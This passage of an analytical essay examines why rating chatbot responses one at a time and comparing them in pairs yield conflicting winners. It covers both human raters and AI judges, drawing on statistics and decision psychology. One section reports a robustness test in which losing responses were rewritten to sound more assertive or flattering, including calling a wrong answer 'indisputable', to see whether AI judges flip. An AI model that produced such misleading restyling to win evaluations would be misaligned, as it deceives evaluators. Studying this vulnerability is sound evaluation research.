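Changing only the display or only the question led to a mismatch on a little over a third of pairs, and changing both added 6 to 11 percentage points. Some of the mismatches after a single change, perhaps most, would have appeared with no change at all, but nobody repeated an identical task, so it is unclear how many. The increase from changing both is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the display and the question each have some effect of their own.

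The format affected judgments of individual sentences far more than judgments of whole systems, because the mismatches largely cancelled out over many texts. The same system came out better in both the error scores and the comparisons for nine of the ten pairs, and for the tenth the comparisons showed no significant difference.

### The designs compared

Two more studies from 2026 used the same people for both formats, on material other than text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts rated Chinese paintings, took a two-day break, and then compared the paintings in pairs. The ratings always came first so that the comparisons could not influence the scores, and the break made it harder to remember particular numbers. The experts also judged 30 pairs twice and made the same choice both times on 78 to 93 percent of them, depending on the expert. The main reliability figures compare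 the experts with each other, but because the same experts did both tasks, with a delay and repeated pairs, the design would also allow each expert's ratings to be checked against their own comparisons.

In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers looked at two charts one after the other and rated each for readability, precision and aesthetics. They then saw both charts together and chose one or declared a tie. Volunteers rated the first chart before seeing the second, but the first chart may have influenced how they rated the second.

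The table sets out the text studies along with the earlier result. Mismatches and reversals are shares of all pairs.

| Study | Who judged | Visible during rating | Time between formats | Ties in comparisons | Mismatch | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, human raters | Different people; answers combined | One response | Does not apply | Allowed, but discouraged | 59% | 14% |
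| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Same people; individual answers | One response | Different times | Allowed | 40% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Same pool of people; three answers averaged | Both responses | None | Not allowed, but averages can tie | At least 20% | No overall rate stated |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Same pool of people; three answers averaged | Both responses | None | Not allowed, but averages can tie | Limited by the guidelines | Against the guidelines |
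| Song and colleagues | Same people; three answers averaged | One translation | About a year | Allowed | 43% and 46% | At least 17% and 23% |

The rows of the mismatch column differ in more than their raters. Mismatches fell from 59 percent in the first row to 40 percent in the second partly because fewer pairs had a tie in one format and a winner in the other (28 percent, down from 45 percent). The reversal rates were similar, at 14 and 12 percent, but the first study had far fewer pairs with a winner in both formats, so fewer pairs could reverse. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, reversals fell from 34 percent to between 17 and 23 percent. This is the fairest comparison between the two studies, but they used different responses as well as different designs, and the first combined several people's answers while the second used individual ones.

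The HelpSteer2-Preference figures don't belong in that comparison, because the annotators saw both responses whether they were rating or ranking them. The figures do show that people who have just compared two responses while scoring them often still prefer one when the scores are equal.

Reversals were not rare in the translation results, even though the same people used both formats. Of the pairs with a winner in both formats, at least 23 percent reversed for Chinese to English and at least 30 percent for English to German. Those rates are roughly similar to the 34 percent from the study with different people, so how close the responses are, and how carefully people score them one at a time, may matter as much as whether the same people use both formats.

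## What a single fixed preference would produce

Even a rater with a single, unchanging utility for each response would sometimes give ratings that disagree with their rankings, because rating scales are coarse and raters make random errors. When several raters share the work, differences in their leniency add more mismatches. Mismatches are evidence against a fixed preference only if there are more of them than these causes would produce.

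### Rounding to the nearest step

Suppose a rater's utilities for two responses are 5.2 and 5.4. On a 1-to-7 scale both round to 5, so the ratings tie, but in a comparison the rater can pick the second response. The pair counts as a mismatch even though the preference never changed. If utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between two steps, responses whose utilities differ by d < 1 get the same rating with probability 1 − d. A gap of 0.2 produces a tie 80 percent of the time. In a batch of pairs with gaps spread evenly from 0 to 2, a quarter would tie in the ratings but have a winner in the comparisons.

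Rounding alone cannot reverse the order of two scores. A coarse rating scale can therefore explain why two responses receive the same rating when one wins the direct comparison, but not why the lower-rated response wins.

*TrustJudge* gives an idea of how much coarse scores matter for AI judges. The judges scored each response from 1 to 5 and also compared the responses directly, using about 10,800 pairs. With ordinary scores, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, had a conflict ratio (the study's equivalent of the mismatch rate) of 23.32 percent.

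The team then made the scores finer in two ways. It asked for scores out of 100, and it replaced the single score the judge model would have written with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. In an example from the paper, a judge assigned a probability of 62 percent to a 3 and 38 percent to a 4. Its ordinary score would be 3, but the weighted average is 3.38, which separates this response from one the judge is certain deserves a 3. The 100-point scale alone reduced the conflict ratio to 17.94 percent, weighting alone to 17.08 percent, and both together to 14.89 percent.

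More than a third of this judge's conflicts disappeared once its scores became finer. For GPT-4o, the ratio fell only from 27.95 to 22.60 percent, so about four fifths of the conflicts remained. Finer scores brought no improvement on mathematics questions, which the team tested with three smaller judges. Not all of the remaining conflicts are reversals, since finer scores can also turn a tied comparison into a conflict.

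Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, reported figures that separate ties from reversals. They took 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected, and asked twelve other models to score every response individually. The results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Result of the scores | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 1 to 10 |
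|---|---|---|
| Preferred response scored higher | 50.1% | 61.2% |
| Equal scores | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| Rejected response scored higher | 7.4% | 11.7% |

On the five-point scale, this judge agreed with GPT-4 on 50.1 percent of pairs when ties counted as wrong and 92.6 percent when they counted as right. The treatment of ties can therefore change a result substantially, although these figures measure agreement between two models rather than a judge's consistency with its own comparisons.

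Finer scales also produce more reversals, in which a judge orders a pair the opposite way to GPT-4. Moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale reduced ties by 15.4 percentage points. Of these, 11.1 points went to the response GPT-4 preferred and 4.3 to the other one, so about 28 percent of the newly separated pairs were reversals, compared with 13 percent of the pairs that the five-point scale had already separated. All twelve judges had fewer ties and more reversals on the ten-point scale. The pairs that only a finer scale can separate are close, and judges often get close pairs wrong.

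A longer scale also helps only if the judge uses all of it. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) had models score political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the answers clustered on a few numbers. One model gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Comparisons produced better measurements than raw scores, but probability-weighted scores did better still. The models therefore had finer information about the texts than their written scores showed, as one would expect if both formats reflected a single quantity and the rating scale hid part of it.

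Changing the scale also affects scores in ways that rounding doesn't explain. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. People and models agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. The study also compared each model's own scores across the three scales. If a model simply rescaled one internal number, those scores should agree almost perfectly. They came close for tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but agreed much less for open-ended answers and summaries. Some of that drop may be random variation, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

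### Lenient and harsh raters

Two raters can agree completely about which response is better and still use different parts of the scale. Suppose both think that response A is one point better than response B. The lenient rater gives high scores and the harsh rater gives low ones:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 6 | 5 |
| Harsh rater | 4 | 3 |

Both raters would choose A over B in a comparison. But if the harsh rater scores only A and gives it a 4, and the lenient rater scores only B and gives it a 5, the ratings imply the opposite preference.

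The statistical model that Li and colleagues use makes the reason plain. It treats a score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and random error. When one person scores both responses, the rater effect appears in both scores and cancels out of the difference. When two people each score one, it stays in:

score of A − score of B = (item A − item B) + (rater 1 − rater 2) + error

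Suppose leniency follows a bell curve across raters with a standard deviation of one point. The difference in leniency between two random raters then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If a different rater scores each response, a response that is a full point better will get the lower score 24 percent of the time, even if neither rater makes a mistake. Two experts in the study of Chinese paintings did differ by about this much, with average scores 1.35 points apart on a five-point scale. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect but does not remove it.

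Leniency could have produced some of the reversals in the human data from Bansal and colleagues. It can't explain those among the Birmingham students, who each scored both responses, unless a student's standards shifted between the two. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) points out that a rater's bias may change over time. Someone who grows stricter during a long session will give lower scores to later responses.

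Existing data show signs of such instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two human feedback datasets for cases where one person gave very similar prompts and responses scores at least 15 points apart, and it reports systematic inconsistencies. Some of these gaps may reflect a real difference in quality, since the items were similar but not identical.

### Random error

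Suppose a rater has a definite order for two responses, and the ratings recover it with probability p and the comparison with probability q. "Right" here means only that the answer matches the rater's own order. If an error in one format makes an error in the other no more or less likely, there are four possible outcomes:

| Ratings | Comparison | Probability | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | pq | Same |
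| Right | Wrong | p(1 − q) | Opposite |
| Wrong | Right | q(1 − p) | Opposite |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p)(1 − q) | Same |

The two formats name opposite winners when exactly one of them is wrong, so

reversal rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If both formats are equally accurate, the disagreement rate becomes 2p(1 − p). With p = q = 0.78, the rate is 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.34, which matches the 34 percent from Bansal and colleagues' human raters, counting only pairs with a winner in both formats. Each format would need to be wrong on only 22 percent of pairs to produce that much disagreement. For the students' range of 17 to 23 percent, each format would need to be right between 87 and 91 percent of the time.

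The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allow a rough check on whether 78 percent is a realistic accuracy, because the same formula applies to two attempts in one format. Participants failed to choose the same response 32 percent of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80 percent. When they had first called a response only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which corresponds to 71 percent. The samples are small and the material was different. The true accuracy may also be a little higher, because a repeat answer of "about the same" counted as a failure. Still, ordinary inconsistency of this size would be enough to produce the 34 percent.

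### Why close pairs conflict most

The formula from Christiano and colleagues makes wrong choices more common between close options. If ratings and comparisons are equally noisy, it also gives the reversal rate for any gap in utility:

| Utility gap | Right winner in each format | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
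| 4 | 98% | 4% |

At a gap of zero there is no right winner, so each format picks at random and they disagree half the time.

AI judges show a similar pattern within a single format. When the school texts in *Pair Difficulty Matters* swapped places, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice on 66 percent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 percent of the most distant quarter. The paper also explains why the weight given to a reversal should depend on the gap between the responses. For a gap of 3, the formula makes the right choice about 20 times as likely as the wrong one, while for a gap of 0.1 the two are almost equally likely. Frequent reversals between an excellent response and a poor one would therefore be strong evidence against a single fixed preference, but reversals between near-equals are almost no evidence against it.

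Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured the same effect across formats. Each question had six answers, written by six models of very different ability in the easy set and by one capable model in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7 percent of easy pairs but only 41.5 percent of hard ones, and agreement also fell for all twelve other judges. The hard-set figure is below 50 percent partly because equal scores can't count as agreement when the comparison picks a winner.

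Human judgments also conflicted when the format stayed the same. Feng and colleagues gave each pair to two graduate students in opposite orders, and the students' comparisons disagreed on 14.5 percent of easy pairs and 33.2 percent of hard ones. The hard set resembles the material from Bansal and colleagues in that each set's responses all came from a single model.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The 78 percent figure assumes the two formats are equally accurate. Shah and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. They randomly assigned workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either to estimate quantities, such as the area of a circle, or to say which of two was larger. They then converted the estimates into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. The last column below applies the random-error formula to the two error rates.

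| Task | Wrong in comparisons | Wrong in converted estimates | Opposite winners expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 22% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 26% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 39% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 47% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 49% |

Comparisons were more accurate than ratings on every task, by 4 to 29 points. If the same is true of judging chatbot responses, the 34 percent rate could come from comparisons that are right 90 percent of the time and ratings that are right 70 percent. The expected rate of conflict is also high for objective facts such as the area of a circle, so a high reversal rate does not require the question to be subjective.

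Shah and colleagues go further and argue that people can't be comparing two items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher, because converted ratings would then be as accurate as direct comparisons. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) used data from six such tasks to formally test whether direct comparisons and converted ratings could have come from the same set of probabilities. If they had, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance only 0.3 percent of the time.

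Both results are good evidence that the formats produce different data, but neither rules out a single underlying order. Someone may know that one distance is longer than another without being able to estimate either in miles. Choosing a number adds error, so ratings would be noisier reports of the same utility. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more on subjective tasks, because those tasks had the lowest p-values. But a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. City distances had a p-value of 0.75, which is no evidence of a difference, even though Shah and colleagues had found error rates of 17 and 46 percent on that task.

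Independence is a weaker assumption. Both formats are likely to go wrong on the same close pairs, and shared difficulty reduces the number of reversals. If accuracy varies from pair to pair, the expected rate is

reversal rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − 2 × covariance of the two accuracies

where p and q are now averages over all pairs. The covariance is positive if pairs that are easy in one format tend to be easy in the other. Suppose both formats are right 95 percent of the time on half the pairs and 60 percent of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is 77.5 percent, and the simple formula would predict a reversal rate of 35 percent. The actual rate would be 29 percent.

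Explaining a rate of 34 percent therefore requires more error than the simple calculation suggests. If half the pairs were easy enough for 95 percent accuracy, random error could not push the overall rate above 30 percent, however close the other pairs were. Most of Bansal and colleagues' pairs would have to be close. That is plausible for short responses from one small model, but nobody has measured it. When the same people use both formats, remembering their earlier answers also reduces the number of reversals.

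The calculation also assumes that all raters rank the responses in the same order. If they don't, differences in taste can produce the same figures as error. Suppose 78 percent of people firmly prefer response A, the other 22 percent firmly prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. A rating from one random person and a comparison from another would favour opposite responses 34 percent of the time. Researchers cannot separate taste from error when different people use each format. But the students each used both formats and still produced reversals, so differences in taste are not the whole explanation.

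### The same question fifty times

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured random error in AI judges by repeating each judgment 50 times. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged a pair of responses for each of 29 tasks, both by comparing the two responses and by scoring each one from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's comparisons went against its own most common answer. The rate was 2.9 percent on 14 tasks and 23.6 percent on the other 15, which were mostly coding, writing and reasoning. Under the random-error formula, two runs of the same comparison on those 15 tasks would disagree about a third of the time, even with no change of format.

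The two judges' scores barely separated the responses, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points, and many tasks with almost no gap had unstable comparisons. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates differences that hardly exist. A fixed utility with random error would produce the same pattern, because two responses with nearly equal utilities should get similar scores and unpredictable choices. The scale also left little room for a gap, since both sets of responses averaged above 9 out of 10.

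The scores were also noisy, with an individual score typically varying by about 0.6 points around its average. If the real gap is 0.36 points, one score for each response will put them in the right order only about two thirds of the time, ignoring rounding. A researcher who collected one pair of scores and one comparison would find many reversals and might attribute them to the format.

Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses and tested only two models from one company, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. They also depend on temperature. At 0, the share of comparisons that went against the usual answer fell to 2.8 percent for one judge and 7.9 percent for the other.

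This complicates the random-error explanation for the AI judge in Bansal and colleagues' study, because that judge also ran at a temperature of 0. If its answers were similarly stable, its reversals came mostly from something that would recur on every run, such as the effect of each prompt's wording. Wording can have a large effect even within one format. When Yagubyan rephrased the comparison prompt without changing its meaning, the judges' most common answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. Studies should therefore compare an AI judge's disagreement across formats with its disagreement across two wordings of the same format and across identical runs.

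### An experiment that would isolate the format

To measure how the format affects people's judgments, researchers could have the same raters judge the same responses in two rounds of ratings and two rounds of comparisons. Weeks between rounds would make it harder to remember earlier answers. Each rater would get the rounds in a random order, so that practice and fatigue would not favour one format. The items would also appear in a new order each time. Li and colleagues similarly had every rater use every scale in random order, but did not repeat any scale. The instructions would define quality the same way in every round, and the pairs would range from nearly equal to very different.

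The repeats show how much disagreement to expect without a change of format. Let R be the reversal rate between the two rounds of ratings, C the rate between the two rounds of comparisons, and X the rate between a round of ratings and a round of comparisons. If a fixed order and independent errors are the only things at work, the random-error formula gives

1 − 2R = (2p − 1)²

1 − 2C = (2q − 1)²

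1 − 2X = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and therefore

1 − 2X = √((1 − 2R)(1 − 2C))

The last line contains only rates that researchers can observe, so they need not assume that the formats are equally accurate. For example, if repeated ratings reverse 25 percent of the time and repeated comparisons 16 percent, the two formats should disagree about 21 percent of the time. A rate near 21 percent would fit a single preference reported with error, while a rate of 30 percent would suggest that the format itself had changed some judgments. Distinguishing 30 percent from 21 would take roughly 400 pairs with a winner in every round. Detecting a rate only five points above the prediction would take about 1,200.

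Researchers would need to calculate the rates separately for close and distant pairs, because mixing them can raise X slightly above the prediction even without a format effect. They would also need a measure that includes ties, such as the correlation between the rating gap and the strength of the preference. With a single utility, this correlation across formats should roughly equal the square root of the product of the two repeat correlations, which measure how consistent each format's results are when the task is repeated. The Birmingham students' correlation across formats was 0.55. If both repeat correlations were also 0.55, random error would explain the whole result, but if both were 0.8, much of the disagreement would be due to the format. The students did each task only once, so their repeat correlations are unknown.

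## How seeing responses side by side changes the judgment

If raters in such an experiment reversed their preferences between formats more often than their usual inconsistency would explain, the format would be changing their judgment. The most common explanation is that the format changes how much each quality of a response counts. A rater who cares about both accuracy and polish might give more weight to polish when scoring one response alone and more to accuracy when choosing between two.

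### Weights that depend on the format

Suppose a rater privately marks each response out of 10 for accuracy and for polish, and combines the marks in a weighted sum:

value of a response = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × polish

The weight w depends on the format. In this invented example it is 0.3 for ratings and 0.7 for comparisons.

| Response | Accuracy | Polish | Value when rating (0.3 and 0.7) | Value when comparing (0.7 and 0.3) |
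|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

Response B wins by 1.9 points when the rater scores each response separately, and response A wins by 0.9 when the rater compares them side by side, although the marks on each criterion are the same. A is 3 points ahead of B on one criterion, which has weight w, and 4 points behind on the other, which has weight 1 − w. A's lead is therefore 3w − 4(1 − w) = 7w − 4, so A wins whenever w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The rater uses a w of 0.3 when rating and 0.7 when comparing. The rater makes no mistake in either format, and their preference would reverse again on another day.

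A change in weights can reverse a pair only if each response is better than the other in some respect, because a response that is both more accurate and more polished wins under any weights. With the weights above, every reversal has the more polished response winning on ratings and the more accurate one winning the comparison, whereas two equally noisy formats would produce reversals in both directions equally often. In the human data from Bansal and colleagues, 7.8 percent of pairs reversed in one direction and 6.4 percent in the other, but those directions are defined only by which response happened to be number 1. Looking for a change in weights would require sorting the same reversals by which response was more accurate.

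A regression would use more of the data. For each format, a researcher could estimate

log-odds that A wins = b₁ × (accuracy gap) + b₂ × (polish gap)

Extra random error shrinks b₁ and b₂ by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same, but a change in weights alters it. In the example, the ratio would be 0.43 for ratings and 2.33 for comparisons.

### Bets, prices and products

Psychologists found reversals of this kind long before people began rating language model responses. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between bets with roughly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. After about an hour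 of other work, the students saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In 42.5 percent of all answers, students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and in only 3.1 percent did they do the opposite.

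Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether a fixed order with independent random errors could explain this. If π is the share of cases in which the student truly prefers the safe bet, then

π(1 − π) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

where a and d are the shares of cases in which both answers favour the safe bet or both favour the long shot, and b and c are the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The left side cannot exceed 0.25, but the data gave 0.295. Setting π to 0.5, which gives the closest possible value, doesn't rescue the assumption either, because b and c would then have to be equal.

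A second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, showed which features mattered when students chose between bets and which mattered when they priced them. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the loss made no difference to their relative prices. When the long shot's prize was larger, more students priced the long shot above the safe bet (0.55), but their choices didn't change (−0.03).

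Careful thought did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money and gave every answer three times, and they were reminded of their earlier answers before the last. Eleven still made the expected reversal at least once. One explained that his assessment of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something." Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) later reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that patrons of a Las Vegas casino also used different strategies for choosing and pricing bets.

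Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation depends on the prize being in dollars. Someone pricing a bet starts from that amount and then subtracts too little for the poor odds, while someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. This makes the experiment a weak analogy for text, because no quality of a chatbot's answer comes in units of a seven-point scale. In their earlier work, ratings of how attractive a bet was behaved like choices, with both depending mainly on the odds. The reversal is between choosing and pricing, so it shows that a format can change how much weight people give to the odds and the prize, but it gives no reason to expect a difference between rating and choosing.

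*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compares choice with a task called matching. In a matching version of the example above, the rater would learn that A has accuracy 8 and polish 4 and that B has accuracy 5, then state how much polish B needs to be as good as A. If w is the weight on accuracy, the answer should be 4 + 3w/(1 − w), so the weights can be calculated from it. A w of 0.3 gives 5.3 and a w of 0.5 gives 7. B's actual polish is 8, so either answer implies that B is better. People favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose than when they match, a pattern called the prominence effect.

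*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends this result to ratings. When people judged options with two attributes, such as price and quality, the most important attribute counted most in choices and in judgments of how strongly they preferred one option. It counted least in matching and monetary valuations, with ratings in between. The proposed explanation is that people can settle a choice with a qualitative argument, such as "this one is more accurate", but giving a number requires some trade-off between attributes. This could also apply to text. If raters consider accuracy most important, comparisons should favour the more accurate response more often than ratings do, and graded comparisons such as "A is much better" should behave like plain choices. However, the gap between choices and ratings is likely to be smaller than the gap between choices and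 matching. People in these experiments also saw both attributes directly, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer has to work out how accurate it is.

Choosing and matching tasks use different questions. Psychologists have also kept the question the same and changed only whether people see the options together (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). Preferences can reverse here too. One explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that it is fewer than 20,000. A torn cover looks bad with or without a second dictionary. The number of entries should therefore count for more in joint evaluation, and the cover for more in separate evaluation.

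The study design closest to rating and comparing chatbot responses comes from consumer research. In *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) compared choices between brands with ratings of how likely a person was to buy each one. They propose that attributes that are easy to compare precisely, such as price, matter more in choices, while attributes that are harder to compare but mean more on their own, such as a brand name, matter more in individual ratings.

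Of these explanations, the one based on joint and separate evaluation probably fits text best, because a second response often contains information that the rater needs. If a recipe leaves out the step of resting the dough, a rater who doesn't bake may not notice until another response includes it. A rater who bakes would notice either way, so the effect should be smaller for raters with expertise. It is also unclear which qualities raters can judge in a single response and which need a comparison. Accuracy is easy to compare when two answers give different dates, but not when they are long essays on a disputed question. A confident tone might be meaningful on its own or stand out mainly by contrast. Unless researchers classify these qualities before collecting judgments, they can make the explanation fit almost any reversal between ratings and rankings.

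Researchers also disagree about whether the weights change. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that their data on gambles did not fit contingent weighting theory. They propose that people keep the same values for the odds and the payoffs but combine them by a different rule. In their account, people under some conditions add the values when rating attractiveness and multiply them when setting a price. Changing the rule alone can reverse a preference. For example, if one response has marks of 9 and 3 and another has 5 and 6, adding favors the first (12 to 11) and multiplying favors the second (30 to 27).

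### Scoring both responses together

In a third format, Bansal and colleagues showed raters both responses together and had them score each on the same 1 to 7 scale used for separate ratings. These joint ratings implied a different winner than separate ratings did on 58 percent of 500 pairs, almost the same as the 59.4 percent disagreement between separate ratings and comparisons. The team attributes the disagreement to raters focusing on different qualities when they see two responses.

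The 58 percent figure is hard to interpret because Bansal and colleagues did not have new raters repeat the separate ratings. When two students in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev scored the same responses one at a time, their implied winners differed on 46 percent of pairs. Two unrelated sets of scores with the same totals as Bansal and colleagues' separate ratings would differ on 66 percent. The 58 percent falls between these two figures and is not broken down into ties and opposite winners.

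A more useful test would measure how often the joint ratings agree with the comparisons. If seeing the responses side by side matters most, raters who score both responses together should agree with the comparisons much more often than raters who score them separately. Bansal and colleagues don't report that rate for joint ratings. The close agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators saw both responses, fits the prediction, but the annotators' memory of the scores could also explain it.

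### The reasons raters gave

For 50 prompts, Bansal and colleagues also asked raters to explain their answers. Three people judged each item, with different people in each format. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of these explanations. In the abstract, the team writes that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons. In the body, they describe a pair in which people comparing the responses favoured the second for its density, while those rating them penalised it for being dense.

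None of the raters' published comments on that pair mention density. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that had one blank, contained the word "peeling" and named each of two people only once. Neither response had a blank. The first was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges. The second was a longer story about two people sharing an orange, and it gave away the answer at the end.

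Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the story. One thought it made more sense, and the other liked that it was something of a riddle and found the first response boring. The raters gave the story scores of 2, 1 and 2 and listed the rules it had broken. They gave the first response 4, 4 and 5 for partly following the instructions. So the raters checked the responses against the instructions, while two of the people comparing them judged by general appeal. This differs from the account in the abstract and is the reverse of what the prominence effect would predict if following instructions were the most important quality.

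In a second, similar example, two responses described a series of video games, and both stopped mid-sentence. All three people who compared them preferred the second because it had more information. People who scored the second response alone gave it 2, 6 and 4, and two of them objected that it had merely copied or failed to summarise the text in the prompt. The first response averaged one point higher.

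One possible reason is that people stop counting faults once they see that both responses have failed. If neither question has a blank, they may overlook a few more broken rules and choose the livelier text. They would then be changing how they combine qualities more than how much weight they give each one.

These examples are suggestive at best, because the team selected them for publication and having to write an explanation may have made raters more attentive to rules. In a third published mismatch, the two responses scored 6 and 7, and raters preferred the lower-scoring one two to one, which ordinary disagreement between people could easily explain. The examples also don't show that comparisons generally favour denser text, since the preferred and rejected responses in the full human data had the same average length.

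### Errors that translators noticed only side by side

Reading a second response can also change how accurate the first one seems. In the earlier example with equal weights, B beats A by 6.5 to 6. If reading A reveals a mistake in B and the rater lowers B's accuracy score from 5 to 3, A wins by 6 to 5.5 with the same weights.

Song and colleagues have evidence of this from translators who marked errors in translations shown singly and side by side. The scores were based on those marks, so they could differ only if the translators marked different errors or judged the same ones differently. For Chinese to English, the translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations. Part of the increase came from errors they had previously labeled as terminology or style and now labeled as accuracy. But when the team reviewed 50 random passages from one translation system, it also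 found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked the first time. For English to German, the mix of errors barely changed. The team suggests that accuracy is harder to achieve between unrelated languages, which would leave more errors for translators to notice when they compare two translations.

The translators' greater consistency in marking shared errors was not limited to translations on the same screen.

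| Shared errors marked in both translations | Seen one at a time | Seen in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, the two shown together | 27% | 68% |
| Chinese to English, the two never shown together | 27% | 47% |
| English to German, the two shown together | 45% | 79% |
| English to German, the two never shown together | 46% | 64% |

About half of the improvement therefore appeared even without the other translation in view. Working with pairs may have taught the translators to look for errors they used to miss. They may also have changed in the year between the tasks, since the single translations always came first. Only the additional gain for translations shown together, about 21 points for Chinese and 16 for German, can be attributed to having the other translation in view.

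Translators gave both translations in a pair the same error score more often when they saw them side by side than when they saw one at a time. Ties rose from about 7 percent of pairs in both languages to 17 percent in one and 12 percent in the other, probably because translators marked shared errors more consistently. Agreement between translators also improved when they marked errors side by side, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese and from 0.23 to 0.36 for German. When they chose the better translation without marking errors, alpha rose only to 0.24 in both languages. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing this way requires people to weigh several qualities at once, which they do differently.

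There was little sign that the strength of the other system in a comparison affected a system's average score. In the German task, GPT-4 was compared with two different systems and received nearly identical average scores of −0.29 and −0.31, on a scale where lower is better. It scored −0.27 when its translations were shown alone. Larger shifts on individual passages could still have cancelled out in these averages.

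### Irrelevant style and AI judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges give more weight to irrelevant style when they compare responses than when they score them. They used four open models as judges and took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions answered by six language models. After recording which response each judge preferred, they had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. They told it not to change any factual claims, even wrong ones. In one case, the model called an incorrect arithmetic answer "indisputable".

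The judges then evaluated the pair again. On average, the rewritten response became the winner in about 35 percent of pairs when judges compared the responses, but in only 9 percent when they scored them. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that judges are much more easily distracted when comparing.

Ties complicate that conclusion. On a second dataset of 400 prompts with checkable formatting rules, the team gave judges two responses that followed the rules equally well and differed only in style. When judges scored the responses separately, the scores tied on 85 to 93 percent of pairs. Judges who compared the responses side by side could declare a tie, but did so on only 2 to 7 percent of pairs.

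| Judge | Winner changed, scores | Winner changed, comparisons | Ties on matched responses, scores | Ties on matched responses, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

A format that produces this many ties will change winners less often, even if style affects both formats equally. Suppose a judge values two responses at 5.6 and 5.4, and a more assertive rewrite adds 0.3 to the second. The second response now leads by 5.7 to 5.6, so it wins a comparison. If the scores are rounded to whole numbers, they go from 6 and 5 to a tie at 6. Such ties may explain some of the gap between 35 and 9 percent. The team used the judges' probabilities to calculate finer scores, but those would rarely be exactly equal, so the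 high tie rates suggest that the scores were rounded at some point.

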